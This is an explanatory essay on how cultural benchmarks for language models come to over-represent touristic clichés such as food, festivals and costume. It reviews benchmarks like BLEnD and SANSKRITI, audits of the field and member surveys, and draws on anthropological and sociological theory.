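# Touristic clichés in cultural benchmarks: writing test questions that do not reduce a culture to food, festivals and costume

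## What a touristic cliché is in a test of cultural knowledge

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how well a language model knows or fits the culture of a particular group. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Engineers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and it produces text in reply to what a user types. The web covers some ways of life more than others. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 90 papers, and almost all the studies it covers conclude that models favour, or do better on, Western culture and the English language. Such findings depend on test questions, so what the questions are about matters a good deal.

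An item is a question with its accepted answer or answers, and the answer key is the accepted answers to all the items. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives "Who was the first king?" as a good question for a test of Portuguese culture. A program sends the question to the model in Portuguese, converts the reply and the accepted answer (Afonso Henriques) to lower case, and checks whether the reply contains the answer. If it does, the item counts as correct. The model's score is the percentage of correct items. Other benchmarks have the model pick from a list of options. Branco and colleagues prefer open questions because picking the right answer from a list takes less knowledge.

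Researchers usually call what such a test measures cultural alignment, but they disagree on what that is. Branco and colleagues define it as the ability to know, handle and respect whatever a group regards as its own culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as how closely a model's descriptions of a country match the priorities of the people who live there. By this definition, a model could have every fact right and still be misaligned because it dwells on facts that matter less to those people. Other researchers give a model social survey questions and compare its answers with those of human respondents. Branco and colleagues think this approach is mistaken, because what a group regards as its culture often has little to do with the social class or schooling by which survey researchers sort answers.

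### What counts as culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues found no explicit definition of culture in any paper they surveyed. In practice, the topics covered by a dataset served as the definition. Researchers who collected questions about food and drink, for example, measured knowledge of those topics but presented the results as findings about culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call such stand-ins proxies and think the practice sensible enough, since it is hard to find a single definition that researchers can use. But it means that question writers usually rely on an idea of culture they did not consciously choose.

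The simplest idea of culture is a list of traits, such as a people's dishes, holidays, garments and beliefs. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and found this idea still present in those that check whether a model recognises a country's foods, holidays and practices. Anthropologists began to reject it more than a century ago. Franz Boas argued that a culture makes sense only through its history and circumstances, which a list of traits leaves out.

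In 1973, Clifford Geertz defined culture by meaning rather than by traits. He described it as "webs of significance" that people themselves weave, and asked anthropologists for "thick description" of it. A thin description records what people of a certain kind do or believe, as an observer sees it, while a thick description adds their own account of what they are doing and why. "Greeks do such and such on New Year's Day" is thin. A thick version would also explain who in the family does it, what it would mean to leave it out, and whether the grandchildren still take it seriously. This is hard to fit into a test item, which needs a short answer that a program can check. Geertz gives question writers a reason to distrust easy items, but less help in writing better ones.

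The notion of a touristic cliché depends on how Branco and colleagues define culture. They define a group's culture as what the group itself takes to be its own, the things that distinguish it from other groups and bind its members together. The group may be a nation, a town or a crowd of fans. As an example of what this definition excludes, they write that Portuguese people mostly live in buildings of three to seven floors, but nobody in Portugal considers this part of Portuguese culture.

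The weakness of defining a culture by what its members claim is that members disagree. A member here is a person raised and living in the culture, and everyone else is an outsider. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise benchmark builders for equating a country with a culture, for letting a few annotators (the people who write or label the items) stand for everyone in it, and for treating disagreement as noise. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to specify which members they mean. Still, it has one large practical advantage over a list drawn up at a desk, because question writers can ask people and find out if their assumptions were wrong.

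### The cliché and the encyclopedia

Branco and colleagues mention the touristic cliché in their criticism of BLEnD, a large benchmark of everyday knowledge about 16 countries. They argue that many of its questions, such as one about what young people in Spain usually drink at a night club, call for a generic statement as the answer. A generic statement is a claim about a group that tolerates exceptions and names no quantity, such as "Spaniards eat late". One Spaniard who dines at six does not refute it, and two Spaniards may sincerely believe different generic statements about the same subject. Because no plain fact settles such a question, the person answering tends to rely on a common picture of the country, which is often the one visitors have. Their example of a touristic cliché is a question about what people do in Greece to celebrate New Year's Day.

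Generic and touristic questions have different defects, and a question can have one without the other. The defect in a generic question is its form, because it may have several right answers. The defect in a touristic question is its selection, because it comes from an outsider's picture of the place. "Which pastry is Belém, in Lisbon, famous for?" is highly touristic but has one factual answer. Few visitors would think to ask "What do people usually do when a neighbour's mother dies?", though the question is generic.

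A marker is a visible thing associated with a group, such as a dish, a holiday or a garment. It becomes a touristic cliché when someone chooses it because outsiders associate it with the group, and then uses it as if it stood for the group's culture.

Benchmark builders who want something more concrete than generic statements often write encyclopedic questions, which are about documented facts of a country, such as its geography, history or famous artists. Branco and colleagues grant that such questions avoid the touristic pitfall, but object that members of a culture may not regard these facts as part of it at all. They add that the facts that are cultural tend to belong to so-called high culture (art masterpieces, novelists, Nobel laureates), which the web documents so well that every model has been trained on it. The items therefore have little discriminative power, meaning that they poorly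 separate models that know a culture from models that do not.

Their evidence for this last claim is mostly that models already score well on encyclopedic benchmarks. That is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a high score could also mean that the models know the culture. Quite different models all scoring about the same would show low discriminative power. They do report that pattern for at least one of the benchmarks they review, CultureSynth-7, where the best of 14 models got more than 75% right and the rest followed closely.

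Branco and colleagues judge whether an encyclopedic fact belongs in the test by who knows it. They want the first king of Portugal included because they expect anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal to know him, but they reject a question about who founded the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*.

### Why "touristic"

In 1990 the sociologist John Urry published a book on what he called the tourist gaze, a way of looking at places that people learn from the society around them. In a later version of that book, *The Tourist Gaze*, Urry and Larsen (2011) write that tourists look for whatever contrasts with their own life at home, and that they collect signs. A visitor who sees two people kissing in Paris sees "timeless romantic Paris", and a small village in England becomes "real olde England". Travel writers, photographers, tour operators, local councils and the heritage trade keep producing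 these signs. Urry and Larsen call them "tourist clichés" and point out that in many of them a feature of the place stands in for the place itself.

In extreme cases, the cliché replaces the culture it stands for. Urry (2001), in *Globalising the Tourist Gaze*, gives the examples of Maori and Hawaiian dance, which people all over the world recognise and which have come to signify those cultures so strongly that they overshadow everything else about them. A real place can also fail to match the image people expect. Urry and Larsen retell the philosopher Martin Heidegger's cruise to Greece, during which he worried that the landscape looked more like Italy and that the Greek element was missing. A question writer with the same expectations would have marked accurate answers about Greece as wrong.

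Urry and Larsen also argue that there is no single tourist gaze, because it varies between societies, social groups and periods. A Spaniard knows things about Portugal that a Korean does not, so anyone who calls a test question touristic should be able to say which tourists they mean.

The other idea behind the word comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who analysed social life as a kind of theatre. *Staged Authenticity* (MacCannell, 1973) summarises his distinction between front and back regions. The front region, such as a parlour or reception office, is where hosts meet guests or staff meet customers. The back region, such as a kitchen or boiler room, is where the hosts or staff relax and prepare between performances. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They argue that when a model describes a culture, it describes only the front region and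 misses what members know and care about in the back.

Asking question writers to go backstage is harder than it sounds, and MacCannell's article is largely about why. Tourists want to see the back region too, so their hosts arrange one for them, which MacCannell calls "staged authenticity". He tells of a cloth merchant in the Damascus bazaar who invited a visitor to see his silk factory, then opened a door behind the counter to show two men in their underwear working at a hand loom. MacCannell counts this among the real openings, but a visitor has no sure way to tell a real one from a contrived one, and MacCannell ends up treating front and back as two ends of a continuum. A question about how Andalusian villagers "really" live may therefore rely on the same tourist material as a question about flamenco.

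Urry and Larsen credit a more radical objection to the anthropologist Malcolm Crick. He argues that all cultures are staged, in the sense that people keep inventing them and rearranging their parts, so it is unclear why a show for tourists should be so different from what goes on anyway. If Crick is right, there is no authentic culture behind the show for a test to measure.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues analysed a survey in which respondents in nine countries described, in their own words, what they considered most important in their culture. One French respondent answered only with the baguette, the beret and snails. A German wrote "Berlin wall". Architecture and physical spaces made up about 45% of all labels across the countries, far more than any other category, and townscape is what Urry and Larsen say tourists gaze at. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues write that the respondents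 put backstage matters first, but their own table does not support this. People may give a researcher the list they would give a guest, in which case the survey recorded a front stage too. But it would be rash to define a cliché as something members of a culture privately disown, since a fair number of them evidently do not.

A touristic cliché can be defined just by comparing what outsiders already know about a culture with what its members say matters to them, without assuming that the culture has a hidden, authentic form.

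### Four properties that come apart

Four separate terms make that comparison easier. Sharedness is how many members of the culture know or do the thing an item is about. Distinctiveness is how much the thing, or the right answer, differs from that of other groups. Importance is how much members consider the thing part of their way of life. Outsider familiarity is how many people outside the culture already know the answer.

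People often confuse these four, and "typical" can mean any of them. The table gives some cases. Its ratings are rough judgements for illustration, since nobody has measured these things.

| Subject of the item | Sharedness | Distinctiveness | Importance | Outsider familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of electrons in nitrogen (Portugal) | Medium | None | None | Medium |
| Living in a building of three to seven floors (Portugal) | High | Low | Low | Low |
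| Founder of *Diário de Notícias* (Portugal) | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The family (Brazil) | High | Low | High | High |
| Couples kissing in the street (Paris) | High | Low | Low | High |
| Fado (Portugal) | High | High | High | High |

Branco and colleagues use the nitrogen question as an example of what does not belong in a test of Portuguese culture, because many Portuguese people know the answer but it is the same everywhere. The Brazilian row comes from the survey that MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used. One Brazilian named family, education and financial hardship as the most important things in the culture, though none of the three is unique to Brazil.

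That answer shows how a well-meaning writer can end up with clichés. A writer who insists that every item be distinctive will rule out family, school and money worries, and be left largely with dishes, dances and costumes, because those differ visibly from one country to the next.

Question writers can avoid this problem by looking for distinctiveness in the answer instead of the subject. Every society has families, but people differ over who belongs to one. Branco and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model which explains "the nuclear family" as two parents and their children in one household is probably out of line with Chinese culture. The example is weak because that is what the English term means. A question about who is expected to live with an ageing parent would make the point better.

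In these terms, a touristic cliché is high on outsider familiarity, and the question writer has taken that familiarity as a sign of importance without checking. It may in fact be important.

Two different harms can follow. If outsiders know the answer, the item does little to separate a model with deep knowledge of the culture from one with only guidebook knowledge, which is the main concern of Branco and colleagues. If members do not care about the subject, the benchmark misrepresents them, which is closer to the concern of MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues. An item can do one harm without the other. A question about the baguette misrepresents few French people, but almost everyone can answer it. A question about the usual height of Portuguese apartment buildings might separate residents from outsiders rather well, but it would still be a poor question about Portuguese culture.

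Questions about food are not clichés in themselves. In the survey, cuisine accounts for about 14% of the labels in France and 11% in Italy and in Mexico, but only 2% in Indonesia and a little over 1% in India. Clothing and style reach 6% in Indonesia and do not appear in Brazil. Events such as festivals make up 7.5% in Brazil and 0.2% in South Korea. A language model sorted the answers into these categories, so the figures are rough, and India's low share does not show that Indians care little about food. The figures do suggest that no fixed quota of questions on food, festivals and costume would suit every country. There is nothing wrong with testing knowledge of French cooking and reporting the result as such. The problem arises when questions are chosen because foreigners associate France with food, and the score is then reported as knowledge of French culture.

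### Fado

Fado, the Portuguese genre of melancholy song, is a hard case for any definition of a cliché. Lisbon restaurants sell it to visitors with dinner, and most foreigners would include it in a short list of Portuguese things. Yet Branco and colleagues, who reject touristic clichés, mention it as a real part of the culture that people in Portugal appreciate whatever their level of education.

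The Portuguese researchers make this remark in passing, in an argument about surveys, and give no figures for it. The remark is also about people who already love fado. It implies that schooling does not predict who loves fado, and it leaves open how many people do. So the case for fado's importance rests, for now, on the researchers' word, which is some evidence even without a measurement.

If they are right, a definition that condemned markers by their content or their popularity with tourists would exclude something the Portuguese hold dear. The definition by selection and use gives a more sensible result. The answer to "What is the traditional urban song of Lisbon?" is in any guidebook. A model that answers "fado" has shown very little, and a researcher who counts the point towards knowledge of Portuguese culture is using fado as a cliché. Other questions about fado need not have this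 defect. One could ask what the audience should do when the singer begins, although visitors learn to keep quiet soon after sitting down. Asking a model to complete lines that people in Portugal can finish from memory would probably work better. This would need testing on real members of the culture and real outsiders, because nobody can tell from a question's wording how familiar outsiders are with the answer.

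### The older complaint about a tourist curriculum

Teachers argued about touristic clichés decades before anyone tested a language model. Rethinking Schools' *How Well Are We Nurturing Racial and Ethnic Diversity?* describes a "Tourist-Multicultural" curriculum and calls it the most common problem in both schools and teacher education. Multicultural teaching was meant to teach children about each other's cultures so that they would respect each other and not grow up prejudiced.

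The critics in early childhood education supported what they called the anti-bias approach, which Derman-Sparks (1989) set out in *Anti-bias curriculum*, a handbook for those who work with young children. According to a text from Redleaf Press, the criticism of the "tourist approach" included its overuse of holidays, and some people responded by adopting a "no-holiday" policy instead of rethinking how they taught. This policy deprived children and families of something potentially enriching and let staff avoid a conversation they needed to have. It also led some people to blame the anti-bias approach for a rule that was never part of it, although the 1989 handbook has a chapter of holiday activities.

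## How touristic questions get into a benchmark, and how common they are

Hardly anyone sets out to write touristic questions. BLEnD and SANSKRITI, a large benchmark of Indian culture, both told their question writers to avoid stereotypes. Such questions still get into benchmarks, mostly because of how builders produce questions in bulk. They translate one question for many countries, use one list of topics for every group, collect statements people have posted about cultures, or ask what people in a country usually do.

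### One question for sixteen places

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) created *BLEnD* because, they say, existing benchmarks draw on sources such as Wikipedia, which rarely cover everyday life. They wanted to test whether models know things that everyone in a place knows but hardly anyone writes down, such as what people eat at a birthday, which spices they cook with or what they keep in the backyard.

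The builders asked at least two people from each of 16 countries and regions to write 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, work, and a category for holidays, celebrations and leisure. The writers had to aim for short, concrete answers and avoid yes-or-no questions, "very stereotypical" topics and, as far as possible, factual questions. The builders then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, such as one with a local proper name in it, and turned the remaining 500 into templates. For example, "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" became 16 questions, one for each place. Native speakers translated the questions into the local languages.

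The guidelines gave writers one example of a stereotypical topic, which was who bears more responsibility for looking after children at home. This example discouraged questions about gender roles, which matter a good deal to the people who live with them, but it would not have stopped anyone from asking about a national dish.

Five people from each place then answered each question. They had to be native speakers who came from the place and had spent more than half their lives there, though the builders could not fully meet these requirements for North Korea. In eight countries, the builders recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the other eight places, they found five people themselves, and those five supplied all the answers. All five Ethiopians were men, and all five West Javanese were under 30. Each person could give up to three answers to a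 question, or reply that it did not apply to their culture. One or two reviewers per place deleted nonsensical answers and merged variants of the same answer. A model gets the point for a short-answer question if its reply contains any of the remaining answers.

One of Branco and colleagues' objections to BLEnD is that it moves questions from one country to another. They cite an entry about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. They give entry numbers for both this question and their touristic example, which asks what people do in Greece on New Year's Day. Neither is among the six questions that Myung and colleagues, who built BLEnD, print with answers from all 16 places. By the builders' own rule, the Thanksgiving question should not have been kept, since only one of the 16 places celebrates it. It is less harmful than it looks, though, because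 Chinese annotators could mark it as not applicable, and the builders dropped any question marked that way from the multiple-choice version.

The Greek question is the more serious case because it breaks no rule. It contains no local name, it makes sense in many countries, and Greeks can answer it. But no one checked whether Greeks would think it worth asking.

The six printed questions support the objection about translation better than the Thanksgiving example does. One is about popular street food. In the Arabic version for Algeria, the phrase for "street food" is closer to "popular" or "traditional dishes", and four of the five Algerians answered couscous, a national dish, which the original question was not meant to elicit. Another question is about a popular family activity with a child at the weekend. The Hausa version is roughly about which housework children most like to do at the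 weekend, and three people from Northern Nigeria answered sweeping. Four Chinese annotators answered "Chinese" to a question about which language schools teach besides English. A question about the most important perk for employees had no obvious equivalent in North Korea, so the Korean version offers a choice of state provisions, a commendation or leave at a holiday home.

BLEnD's rule against questions that fit only one country excludes questions that only members of one culture could answer, such as how the audience should behave at a fado evening. Myung and colleagues have a good reason for the rule. They wanted to compare models' knowledge of different countries on the same set of questions, and a separate set for each country makes such comparisons much harder. Builders who want to make these comparisons should weigh them against the loss of culture-specific questions.

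Markers also became more common at a later stage, without anyone choosing them. The table compares the 500 templates with the 37,557 multiple-choice items that the builders generated from them.

| Category | Share of templates | Share of multiple-choice items |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 21% | 33% |
| Holidays, celebrations and leisure | 18% | 29% |
| Sports | 18% | 21% |
| Education | 17% | 8% |
| Work | 14% | 6% |
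| Family | 13% | 2% |

Food and holidays together rose from 39% to 62%, and family almost disappeared as a topic. Myung and colleagues do not explain the shift, but the likely cause is how they chose the wrong options. Each item has one answer from the country in question and three from other countries. A program discarded any foreign answer that resembled a local one, then made an item from every possible set of three among the rest. Five usable wrong answers give 10 items, and ten give 120. People in many countries take their children to the park, so a question about family weekends leaves few usable wrong answers. Dishes differ more from place to place, so a question about food yields many items. The program therefore produced mostly items about dishes and festivals, as a question writer who insists on distinctiveness would.

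Even so, the food questions need not be touristic, and some of BLEnD's results suggest that many are not. When asked about street food, people in the UK named kebabs and burgers as often as fish and chips, and one Spaniard named sunflower seeds. Myung and colleagues also had people sort a sample of wrong answers from GPT-4, the best model at the time. They classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypical. Most of the stereotypical answers concerned food or festivals. The food questions about West Java exposed a cliché that came from the model. GPT-4 often answered them with *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes, whatever the question was.

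The 16 models tested on BLEnD did worse on food and holidays than on work and education, the opposite of what one would expect if the food and holiday questions could be answered from a guidebook. This evidence is not conclusive, since questions with many reasonable answers also produce low scores. But Branco and colleagues cite only a handful of entries out of 500, which shows that BLEnD's procedure lets touristic questions through but not that it let through many.

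### One list of topics for every group

A shared list of topics leaves writers freer than a shared question, because they can still ask something different about each place. But the list determines which topics they cover. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,853 multiple-choice questions on India's 28 states and 8 union territories, sorted under 16 headings. Five of the headings are tourism, festivals, cuisine, costume and nightlife. The others are art, dance and music, rituals, religion, language, history, sports, transport, medicine, famous people and cultural common sense.

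No heading covers family, school or work, while tourism is one of the three headings with the most questions, along with festivals and history. "Costume" means traditional attire and "cuisine" means traditional foods and regional delicacies, which leaves little room for what most people wear and eat every day.

The source texts also push questions toward touristic topics. Maji and colleagues collected texts from Wikipedia, the *Times of India*, Google's Arts & Culture site, a website about Indian customs, and Holidify, a travel site from which they took material on festivals, cuisines and landmarks. Forty annotators then wrote questions from these texts. About three quarters of them were native speakers of an Indian language, and most had lived for over 15 years in a region where their language is spoken. So although most of the annotators were members of the culture, they wrote about topics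 that had already been selected for a travel site or an encyclopedia.

For one of the printed items, for example, an annotator used a passage on the history of the state of Bihar to write a question about which country has a significant tradition of yoga and meditation. The wrong options include China and Thailand. The passage does not mention yoga. Maji and colleagues concede that the question has no direct connection to Bihar, but justify it as part of India's broader heritage.

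The yoga question is also odd because, like about half of SANSKRITI, it describes a cultural marker and asks the model to name the country or Indian state the marker belongs to. That is a task for a visitor or someone playing a quiz. People in Bihar already know where they live, and a person could learn to match every state with its dance and its sari without knowing anything else about life there.

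The results suggest that the country questions are too easy to be of much use. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model even when the benchmark came out, got 90% of them right, and GPT-4o, then one of the strongest, got 93%. They scored 51% and 80% on questions about which Indian state a marker belongs to. A foreigner may well know that yoga is Indian but is less likely to know which state a folk dance comes from.

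Questions on touristic subjects were not always easy, however. Maji and colleagues found that models generally struggled with costume, cuisine and art and did well on religion, medicine and cultural common sense. A question about a garment common in tourist brochures is better described as encyclopedic if the answer depends on a detail that few Indians outside one state would know.

Branco and colleagues reject shared lists altogether, arguing that they impose the same external point of view on every culture. This seems too strong, because BLEnD also uses the same six headings for every culture, and half of them are family, education and work. SANSKRITI's problems come from its choice of headings and the sources of its texts. Still, nobody asked the people of Bihar or Kerala what headings they would use, and they probably would not have suggested nightlife, which is on SANSKRITI's list.

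### Facts collected from what people write about cultures

Some researchers use programs to extract facts about cultures from the web instead of relying on question writers. CultureBank, for example, draws on English-language comments from TikTok and Reddit. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that such projects can yield only stereotypes.

The argument uses the linguistic notion of indexicality. A sign is an index of a group if using it is evidence that a person belongs to the group. For example, many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", while many other Americans call it "soda". Somebody who orders a pop gives a clue to where they come from, even if they don't realize it. This is a first-order index. Once people notice the pattern and begin to talk about it, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge that even someone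 who has never met a Midwesterner can have. Linguists call this a higher-order index.

The facts in a mined dataset generally have the form "in this group, people widely accept that such-and-such". A program finds them where somebody has commented on the group, so it picks up the higher-order association, such as what people believe about how Midwesterners talk, and misses anything that nobody remarks on. The linguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a form of speech that people comment on. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these datasets mainly record the outlook of whoever wrote the comments, perhaps somebody posting about culture shock.

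Higher-order associations can also persist after the facts behind them have changed. Zhou and colleagues cite Pittsburgh, whose "authentic" inhabitants are supposed to be unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. This image comes from the immigrant working class of an industrial city, but many people in Pittsburgh now work in hospitals and universities.

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "stereotype", which normally suggests something false or unfair. But a stereotype in Labov's sense may be true, as the one about "pop" is, and a dataset could consist entirely of such stereotypes and contain no errors. The argument does show that mined facts are a biased selection, because each of them struck somebody as worth mentioning. That bias is what matters for touristic clichés, which are also a fault of selection, and the people most likely to remark on a custom are those who find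 it strange.

The argument also applies only to text about a culture, and the web is full of text that people produce while living in one. A café menu in Minnesota that lists "pop" is first-order evidence, and so is a teenager's message asking a friend to bring some. A researcher who counted which word people used in posts from each state would learn how they talk. Zhou and colleagues do not deny this or dismiss the mined datasets, since a higher-order association usually comes from a real pattern.

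The argument can also be extended to the answers people give researchers, since someone who tells a researcher what young people in Spain drink at a night club is also commenting on a group. But a researcher can ask about things people would never bring up themselves, such as the contents of a backyard. Answers can therefore include what mined text leaves out, if somebody thinks to ask.

Zhou and colleagues support their claim with theory and examples, not measurements. An easy test would be to show outsiders a sample of mined facts and a sample of members' answers to questions like BLEnD's, and see which they already knew. If the claim is right, they should recognise many more of the mined facts. GPT-4's tendency to answer *seblak* fits this prediction, since the model was trained largely on web text and gave a famous dish. When BLEnD's five West Javanese respondents named the street food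 that people like, their most common answers were meatballs and *cilok*, a snack of tapioca balls. However, this is a single case, and it concerns a model's answers rather than a mined dataset.

### "What do people usually do?"

Branco and colleagues object mainly to the form of BLEnD's questions, which tend to call for generic statements. It is hard to say what would make such a statement true. "Most Spaniards have dinner after nine" is true if more than half of them do, but "Spaniards eat late" has no such threshold.

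Whether a generic statement sounds true often depends less on how many cases fit it than on whether the feature is striking or sets the kind apart. English speakers accept "lions have manes", although lionesses and cubs have none, and "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do. The same goes for statements about people. "Scots wear kilts" sounds right, although hardly any Scots wear one on an ordinary day, and "Scots wear trousers" sounds like a joke, although it fits far more of them.

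Generic questions encourage clichés. A person who has to complete the sentence "Scots wear…" will tend to choose something distinctive over something widely shared, and the most distinctive things about a country are often the ones visitors notice. Even a Scot who doesn't own a kilt may answer "kilts".

Because "usually" refers to frequency, the factual answer to "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" should be whatever they drink most often. But hardly anyone who answers the question has seen figures, so people answer it as if it were generic. Rewording the question would not help unless somebody also collected the figures.

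Branco and colleagues find the same weakness in CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions about 45 parts of the world. The CulturalBench paper reports that models often struggle with questions that have several right answers, such as which utensils the Chinese usually use. An answer key that listed only chopsticks would penalise a model that also named the soup spoon. People answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, so the questions cannot be too vague to answer, but people may agree on an answer because they all know the stereotype.

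BLEnD handles the vagueness by accepting every answer that any of the five people gave. This credits unusual but reasonable answers and spares the builders from choosing among their annotators, but it also credits a cliché if only one of the five mentioned it. A model that has learned only the tourist image of Britain can answer "fish and chips" and score as well as one that has learned about the kebabs.

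### How to audit a benchmark

A critic can find a few bad questions in any large benchmark. To learn how common they are, somebody has to code the items, which means going through a random sample and recording the same few things about each one. For touristic clichés, a useful coding sheet would include:

- the subject of the item (food, dress, a festival, family, work and so on)
- whether the answer is a generic statement or a documented fact
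- whether the model has to name the country from a marker
- whether the builders used the same question for other groups

Two people should code the same items separately and report how often their initial codes agreed. The sample need not be large. If 80 of 200 randomly chosen items are about food or festivals, the share in the whole benchmark is probably between 33% and 47%. The share also depends on which unit the auditor counts. Food and holidays make up well under half of BLEnD's templates but well over half of its multiple-choice items.

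This kind of coding can only identify questions that may be touristic, because a question's wording doesn't show how many outsiders know the answer or why the writer chose the question.

### What audits have found

Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, coded 105 text-only datasets used to evaluate models on culture. Two of them read how each paper described its dataset and marked every topic it covered, and a third settled the cases they could not agree on. Food and drink came up in 19 datasets and clothing and grooming in 6, while language came up in 49 and social and political relations, a category that includes norms, morals and religious beliefs, in 59.

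Food appears in 18% of the datasets. Wu and colleagues report 8.1% and call it a share of datasets, but it is a share of all the topic marks they made. By either figure, food and costume do not dominate text benchmarks. Critics who suggest otherwise, perhaps after reading a few well-known examples, are wrong about the field as a whole.

Questions about food may be more common in tests of cultural knowledge than in the 105 datasets as a whole. The full set includes tests of hate speech detection, dialects, social bias and the translation of classical Chinese poetry, where few people would expect questions about food. Wu and colleagues end with a list of all the datasets, which mostly groups similar ones together. The 30 entries from CulturalBench to KorNAT, a Korean benchmark, are largely tests of cultural knowledge and common sense. Sixteen of those 30 cover food, and the 30 also include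 all six of the datasets on clothing. The grouping is rough, but it suggests that about half of the benchmarks that test cultural knowledge contain questions about food.

Wu and colleagues coded whole datasets rather than individual questions, so their survey doesn't show how many touristic questions each dataset contains. BLEnD, in which a fifth of the templates are about food, gets the same mark as FmLAMA, which is entirely about food. The survey also has no category for festivals, so BLEnD's 92 templates on holidays, celebrations and leisure have no mark of their own, and the survey can't be used to estimate how common festival questions are.

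The survey left out benchmarks that use images, where markers are probably more common. Markers are by definition visible, and a wedding dress is easier to photograph than an obligation to one's cousins. WorldCuisines consists of questions about pictures of dishes, and CulturalVQA, another image benchmark, has questions on food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. These two examples do not establish how common markers are in image benchmarks overall.

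In a larger audit, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) coded 277 cultural benchmarks by region and by 14 categories of culture, such as knowledge, artifacts and values. Of the 266 combinations of region and category, 56 (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean had none in 11 of the 14 categories, and Central America had none in 10. Values accounted for 18 of the gaps, social context for 10, and communicative goals (what people are trying to achieve when they talk to each other) for another 10. Knowledge, concepts and artifacts had fewer gaps.

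A shortage of text does not seem to explain the gaps. Al Ghussin and colleagues also sorted a collection of 30.9 billion web documents by region and topic, and found at least 50 documents for each of the 266 combinations. Fifty documents is very few, and the sorting was inaccurate. In a check on 85 topics, the program's category matched the human coders' category only 22% of the time. People coded the benchmarks, so the program's errors do not affect the gaps found there. A simpler explanation is that artifacts and facts have names, which make convenient short answers, while social context seldom has a name.

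One audit found social relations to be the most common topic, and the other found many of its gaps there. Both findings can hold because the audits measured different things. Wu and colleagues used a very broad heading, counting datasets that touch on social or political life anywhere in the world. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked whether each region has at least one benchmark in each of several narrower categories, so there can be dozens of datasets on social norms and still none for the Caribbean.

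The coding of the 277 benchmarks is shaky. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured agreement between the two coders by dividing the number of labels both chose for a benchmark by the number either chose. If one coder picks knowledge and artifacts and the other picks knowledge and values, they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The average was 0.43, and the coders shared at least one label on 89% of the benchmarks. But a single label is enough to fill a gap in coverage, so other coders would probably have found somewhat different gaps. The shortage of benchmarks for the Caribbean looks more reliable than the shortage in any one category, since coders can agree more easily on which region a benchmark covers than on whether it tests values or norms.

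The 14 categories also don't have separate labels for food or dress. When Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted web text, restaurant dining in the United States and travel destinations in Egypt both fell under "concepts". An auditor who wanted to know whether benchmarks contain too many questions about food or dress would have to classify the questions again.

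## Finding out what members count as their way of life

A benchmark builder can ask members which subjects belong in the test before anyone writes a question. SANSKRITI skipped this step, and BLEnD left it to its question writers. There are at least five ways to consult members. The table gives the rough cost of each for one group and what it tends to miss.

| Procedure | Rough cost for one group | What it tends to miss |
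|---|---|---|
| Open survey question | A few hundred paid replies, then translation and sorting | Anything that people need time or a second question to think of |
| Free listing | About 20 short interviews, then sorting | People's reasons, and things too ordinary to mention |
| Workshop | A few people for an hour or more, with a researcher present | The views of people who stayed away or kept quiet |
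| Observation | Months of a researcher's time | Whether members care about what the observer saw |
| Annotators' judgement | Some hours of work by three to five people | Anything outside the material in front of them |

### The Google survey

van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, report a Google survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries, which ran online from September 2024 to January 2025. They got between 302 and 533 replies per country, except in Cameroon, where they got 56. The survey was mainly about generative AI (programs that produce text or pictures on request), but three of its questions were about culture itself.

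One study asked people what they understood by the word "culture". Most replies mentioned language, traditions, beliefs and the arts. Europeans tended to add music, literature and history, while Asians more often wrote about ancestors and the nation. One Nigerian called culture "the total way of life of a group of people".

In another question, respondents chose from a list of 19 "social identities" the three that mattered most when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, followed by family (39%), nationality (36%), ethnicity or tribe (34%), education (29%) and the area where the person lives (25%). Countries differed a great deal. In Indonesia, 74% chose ethnicity and 11% chose education, while in Italy 12% chose ethnicity and 60% chose education. Van Liemt and colleagues write that religion or tradition was in the top three everywhere, but their figures put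 it fourth in South Korea, one percentage point behind ethnicity and area.

The remaining question was which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture people considered most important, and they answered in their own words. This time they named landmarks and dishes. Germans wrote about the Brandenburg Gate and Neuschwanstein Castle, South Koreans about palaces and city gates, and Brazilians about *feijoada* (a bean stew). Some answers were less predictable, such as an Indonesian's description of the offerings people prepare for God and their ancestors before building a house.

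The same people seem to care most about religion and family when they tick boxes, but about castles and stews when they write their own answers. However, the list of 19 options included no buildings, food, clothes or festivals, so it cannot show that anyone ranks religion above cooking. "Religion or tradition" is also broad enough that someone thinking of Christmas dinner could have ticked it.

It is also unclear who answered. Respondents had to live in the country and read the survey language, but did not have to come from there. One person in the United Arab Emirates named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments in reply to a later question. Respondents in India and Nigeria had to answer in English. van Liemt and colleagues call the sample nationally representative, yet their table of ages puts two thirds of the Indonesian respondents between 35 and 44 and every Nigerian respondent under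 35. These figures look more like an error in the table than the ages of several hundred people, so the real mix of ages is unclear.

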